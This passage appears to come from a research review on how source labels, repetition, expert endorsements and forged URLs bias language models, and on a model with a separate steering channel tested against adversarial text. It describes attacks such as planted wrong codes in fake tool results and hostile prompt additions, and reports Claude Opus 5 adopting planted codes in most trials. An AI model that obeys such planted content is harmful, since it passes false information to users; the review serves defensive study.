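Warning the model that repetition shouldn't influence its choice reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B so that its answers to prompts with a repeated table matched the original model's answers without the repetition, and added a request to consider credibility. When an unsourced claim that appeared twice conflicted with a government source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from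 45.9 points to 9.6. The ordinary preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

These were forced choices between tidy tables, where a program could delete the duplicate. Real web pages repeat a claim in different words, and it is harder to tell whether they copied one another.

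### An expert who endorses the wrong answer

A source label can also make a model answer wrongly when it would otherwise be right. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, attributing an answer to a person of a given rank without giving reasons. They tested eleven models with four ranks in each field, using endorsements of both right and wrong answers.

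The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights. Without an endorsement, the model scored 54.3% on a set of medical questions.

| Person who endorses an answer | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
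| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer cut the model's accuracy to 18.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It also made the model more confident, concentrating its probabilities on fewer answers.

The first row is stranger, because the first-year student's endorsement hurt accuracy more when the student was right than when the student was wrong. Two Gemma models show the same pattern on these questions. Their accuracy fell by eight or nine points when the student was right and rose by one or two when the student was wrong. A beginner's endorsement seems to have made models more likely to choose a different answer. If so, a forger could use a low-status label to discredit a true statement.

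Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their test doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Reasoning models normally work through a problem in writing, and the test read off the probabilities of the answer letters before the models could write anything. The size of each change is also uncertain. Qwen2.5-14B scored 18.1 points *higher* on the medical set when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, so the extra line may have helped some models by making clear that the answer should be a letter. The difference between the student and physician results is firmer evidence, since the two prompts differ only in the title.

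### Where a source's reputation acts inside a model

Liao and Cao studied models that read images of news pages and looked for where an outlet's name affects the verdict. They asked the models whether a page came from a credible source and measured the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the name at the top of the page from the *New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, lowered this score from 6.3 to −4.6.

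Next, they made two versions of each article, one well sourced and one full of warning signs, such as anonymous sources and sensational wording. Badly sourced articles under reputable names averaged 1.58, or a probability of about 83% that the source was credible. Well-sourced articles under disreputable names averaged −1.00, or about 27%. Overall, the outlet had about 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing, or about 1.5 times as much when it appeared only as a bare domain, with no logo or name. The model could still distinguish good sourcing from bad. When they asked it whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended almost entirely on the text rather than the outlet.

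To find where the verdict forms, the researchers copied the model's internal activations from one page to another, one layer at a time. If copying a layer also transfers the verdict, the information that decides it has reached that layer. Copying had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the network. The verdict transferred at layers 19 to 21 of 28, and at the same relative depth in a model from another family. Differences in outlet and in evidence transferred equally well there, so both seem to feed into one judgement. The outlet outweighs the evidence because it contributes the larger signal.

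Mammen and colleagues computed the difference between a model's activations on expert-sounding answers and on beginner-sounding ones, neither of which included titles. Subtracting that difference while the model ran made the model less likely to follow a wrong answer endorsed by a physician. A title and an expert tone seem to act partly through the same internal features, so a forger who writes in an expert tone might get some of the benefit of a title without claiming one.

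Unlike Khan and colleagues, Liao and Cao found an instruction that worked. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's override of the content by 89%. The material may explain the difference. Liao and Cao's articles differed sharply in sourcing, which gave the model something else to judge by, whereas Khan and colleagues' real news articles on a single event may have been harder to tell apart. But the models, questions and measures also differed, and neither study shows that such an instruction would work on a new task.

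### What carries over to URL steering

These experiments show how a label changes a model's judgement of text it reads. Their percentages don't apply to URL steering, where the label changes the text the model writes.

Suppose a page with the address en.wikipedia.org opens with the false claim that coffee cures malaria. An instruction-tuned model that has to choose between this page and another may give the claim more weight because of the address. A base model conditioned on the address instead predicts how a Wikipedia page with that opening would continue. It might invent clinical trials, or it might add that doctors reject the idea. No published test appears to show which would be more common. Inventing trials would be worse than giving the claim too much weight, because the model would add false evidence in an encyclopedia's tone.

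URL conditioning also lacks any check on the source, and how a name looks very likely matters there too. The results for invented sources offer some support for the idea that fabricated URLs can work. Those models could only have told a made-up civil registry from a made-up username by the form of the name, and an address such as www.factquizmaster.com also depends on its form. However, those models were mostly larger than the URL-conditioned ones, and they saw names written in plain words.

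A model that learned from source labels in pretraining and then went through instruction tuning might continue text in a source's style when it writes and also overrate that source when it reads. StepFun's model had both kinds of training, but its technical report describes no test of forged labels.

### When the text contradicts its label

The effect of a source label depends on what the text says. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate the credibility of impressive-sounding but meaningless statements on a seven-point scale. Each statement was attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. For statements in New Age language, GPT-5 rated the spiritual leader 0.92 points higher than the scientist. For statements in the vocabulary of physics, it rated the scientist 0.36 points higher. The reversal came mainly from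 lower ratings for the spiritual leader, which is consistent with a penalty for speaking outside his field. The study used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

Text that doesn't match the source URL could weaken the URL's effect, because in the mixture formula enough contrary text can outweigh a URL that counts only as evidence. Repeating the URL further down might help, but an opponent can add text too.

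#### A channel that the text cannot write to

Castillo and colleagues remove the control signal from the text. In their model, Mancelle-3B, a separate encoder receives the signal, and the decoder, which writes the text, reads the encoder's output at every layer. The encoder takes no input from the decoder, so a sentence in the prompt can't change how the encoder represents the signal.

The researchers got the features that make up the signal by running the training text through Gemma 3, a Google model, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many features that often correspond to recognisable topics or styles. They discarded the unclear and redundant features and grouped the rest, reducing 65,536 features to 844.

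For training, the researchers cut documents into segments of about 256 tokens and labelled each one with some features it contained and some it lacked. The decoder then learned to predict each segment from the preceding text and these features. To make it rely on the features, they spliced in a segment from another document at 15% of the boundaries.

When the model writes, it predicts the features of the next segment and feeds them to the encoder. A user steers it by blending chosen features into that prediction. This happens at every segment, so the signal doesn't weaken over a long text, as the signal from a URL at the start may. But the model predicts the features from the text, so an attacker could in principle use hostile text to distort the prediction indirectly. Castillo and colleagues expect that this would require access to the model's internals.

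#### Steering strength and fluency

The closest comparison model is Pythia-2.8B, which was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. Mancelle-3B was trained on about 500 billion, but these came from repeated passes over only 54 billion tokens of text. The other two comparison models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, were each trained on more than 10 trillion.

At the setting that gave its concept score of 1.31, Mancelle-3B averaged 0.97 out of 2 for fluency and 1.79 for following the instruction. The fluency score may be too low. Human raters checked a sample of replies from various models and methods, and they gave the full 2 to 73 of the 126 replies that the judge model had given a 1 for fluency.

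Steering an ordinary model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations did far worse. On Pythia, one such method reached a concept score of 1.11, close to Mancelle-3B's 1.31, but fluency fell to 0.03 and the text was barely readable.

#### Resistance to text that opposes the signal

In the adversarial tests, an attacker could add text after the user's instruction to try to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply usable. In two of the tests, the attacker saw only the model's replies and improved its additions by trial and error. In another, it had full access to the model and could optimise the added input directly. Each test covered 50 concepts.

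The table shows how much of the concept score remained. For the Pythia model tuned a second time, the full-access figure is a range that also covers a related version.

| Model and steering method | Kept when a language model proposed the additions | Kept when the attacker had full access |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal fitted from examples | 92% | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a one-sentence description | 88% | 81% |
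| Pythia-2.8B, tuned again, request in the prompt | 85% | 33–42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, request in the prompt | 26% | About half or less |
| SmolLM3-3B, request in the prompt | 19% | About half or less |

In the remaining test, the researchers trained a separate attacker for each concept. These attackers removed the concept in 2 of 37 cases when Mancelle-3B's signal came from examples, and in 21 of 47 cases for the retuned Pythia. Against some other combinations of model and method, they succeeded up to 95% of the time.

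The control channel was clearly harder to override than a request in the prompt to Qwen or SmolLM3. Its advantage over the retuned Pythia depends on the attacker. In the weakest test, Pythia started with a higher score and kept 85% of it, so it probably still expressed the concept more strongly than Mancelle-3B. With full access, the order reversed, as Mancelle-3B's scores stayed at about 1.0 while Pythia's fell to 0.56.

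A smaller experiment makes it less likely that differences in training data explain the result. The researchers trained two models on the same data, one with 412 million weights and the control channel, and one with 399 million weights and no channel. After the attacks on the input, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept. The model without it never scored above 0.83, even with its best steering method.

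These comparisons still don't isolate the benefit of keeping the signal separate. Mancelle differs from the other models in two ways: it trained on control signals throughout pretraining, and it received them through their own channel. A third model, trained on the same features but with the list written into the text, would show how much each difference contributed. That model would also be the most similar to a URL-conditioned one, so its results would be the best available indication of how well a URL holds up against hostile text.

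The protection covers only attacks made through the input. When the attacker could write directly into the model's internal activations, Mancelle-3B's steering weakened about as much as the other methods did. An attacker would normally need to run their own copy of the model to do this, because sending it text over the internet doesn't give access to its activations.

### Who set the signal?

Mancelle-3B's signals describe a text's content, not its source. A developer could presumably feed a domain name through a separate encoder too, but Castillo and colleagues don't try this. Their features also take a lot of computation to produce. Labelling enough text for a single pass, without repetition, would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

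A separate channel stops later text from overwriting the signal, but it doesn't verify who set it. If an assistant copied the address given on a web page into such a channel, a forged Wikipedia address would be harder to correct than one in the prompt, because contradictory text further down would have less effect on it.

Any check on a source has to come from outside the model. An experiment with a recent model, Claude Opus 5, suggests that such a check helps much more than a warning label. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked the model for the code assigned to an item and planted a wrong code in a record that looked like the result of a database lookup. The model could decline to answer, but it gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record had a field marking it as unchecked. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model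 a tool that could look up the true code. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code, although 96 of the conversations contained one.

The task was artificial and gave the model little information besides the planted record. The rates were also unstable. A repeat of the first condition four days later produced 7 wrong codes in 24 trials. In another version, the user told the model in advance to inspect two records, and it adopted the wrong code almost every time, whether the code came in a lookup result or in plain text.

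To guard against forged source URLs, the program that downloads a page can fill in the address itself, as the crawler did for the training data. The address would then come from the site the program contacted, so someone writing a page elsewhere could no longer label it as Wikipedia. But a correct domain may still reveal little about the author, since a reader's comment on the *Guardian*'s website has the same domain as the newspaper's own reporting.
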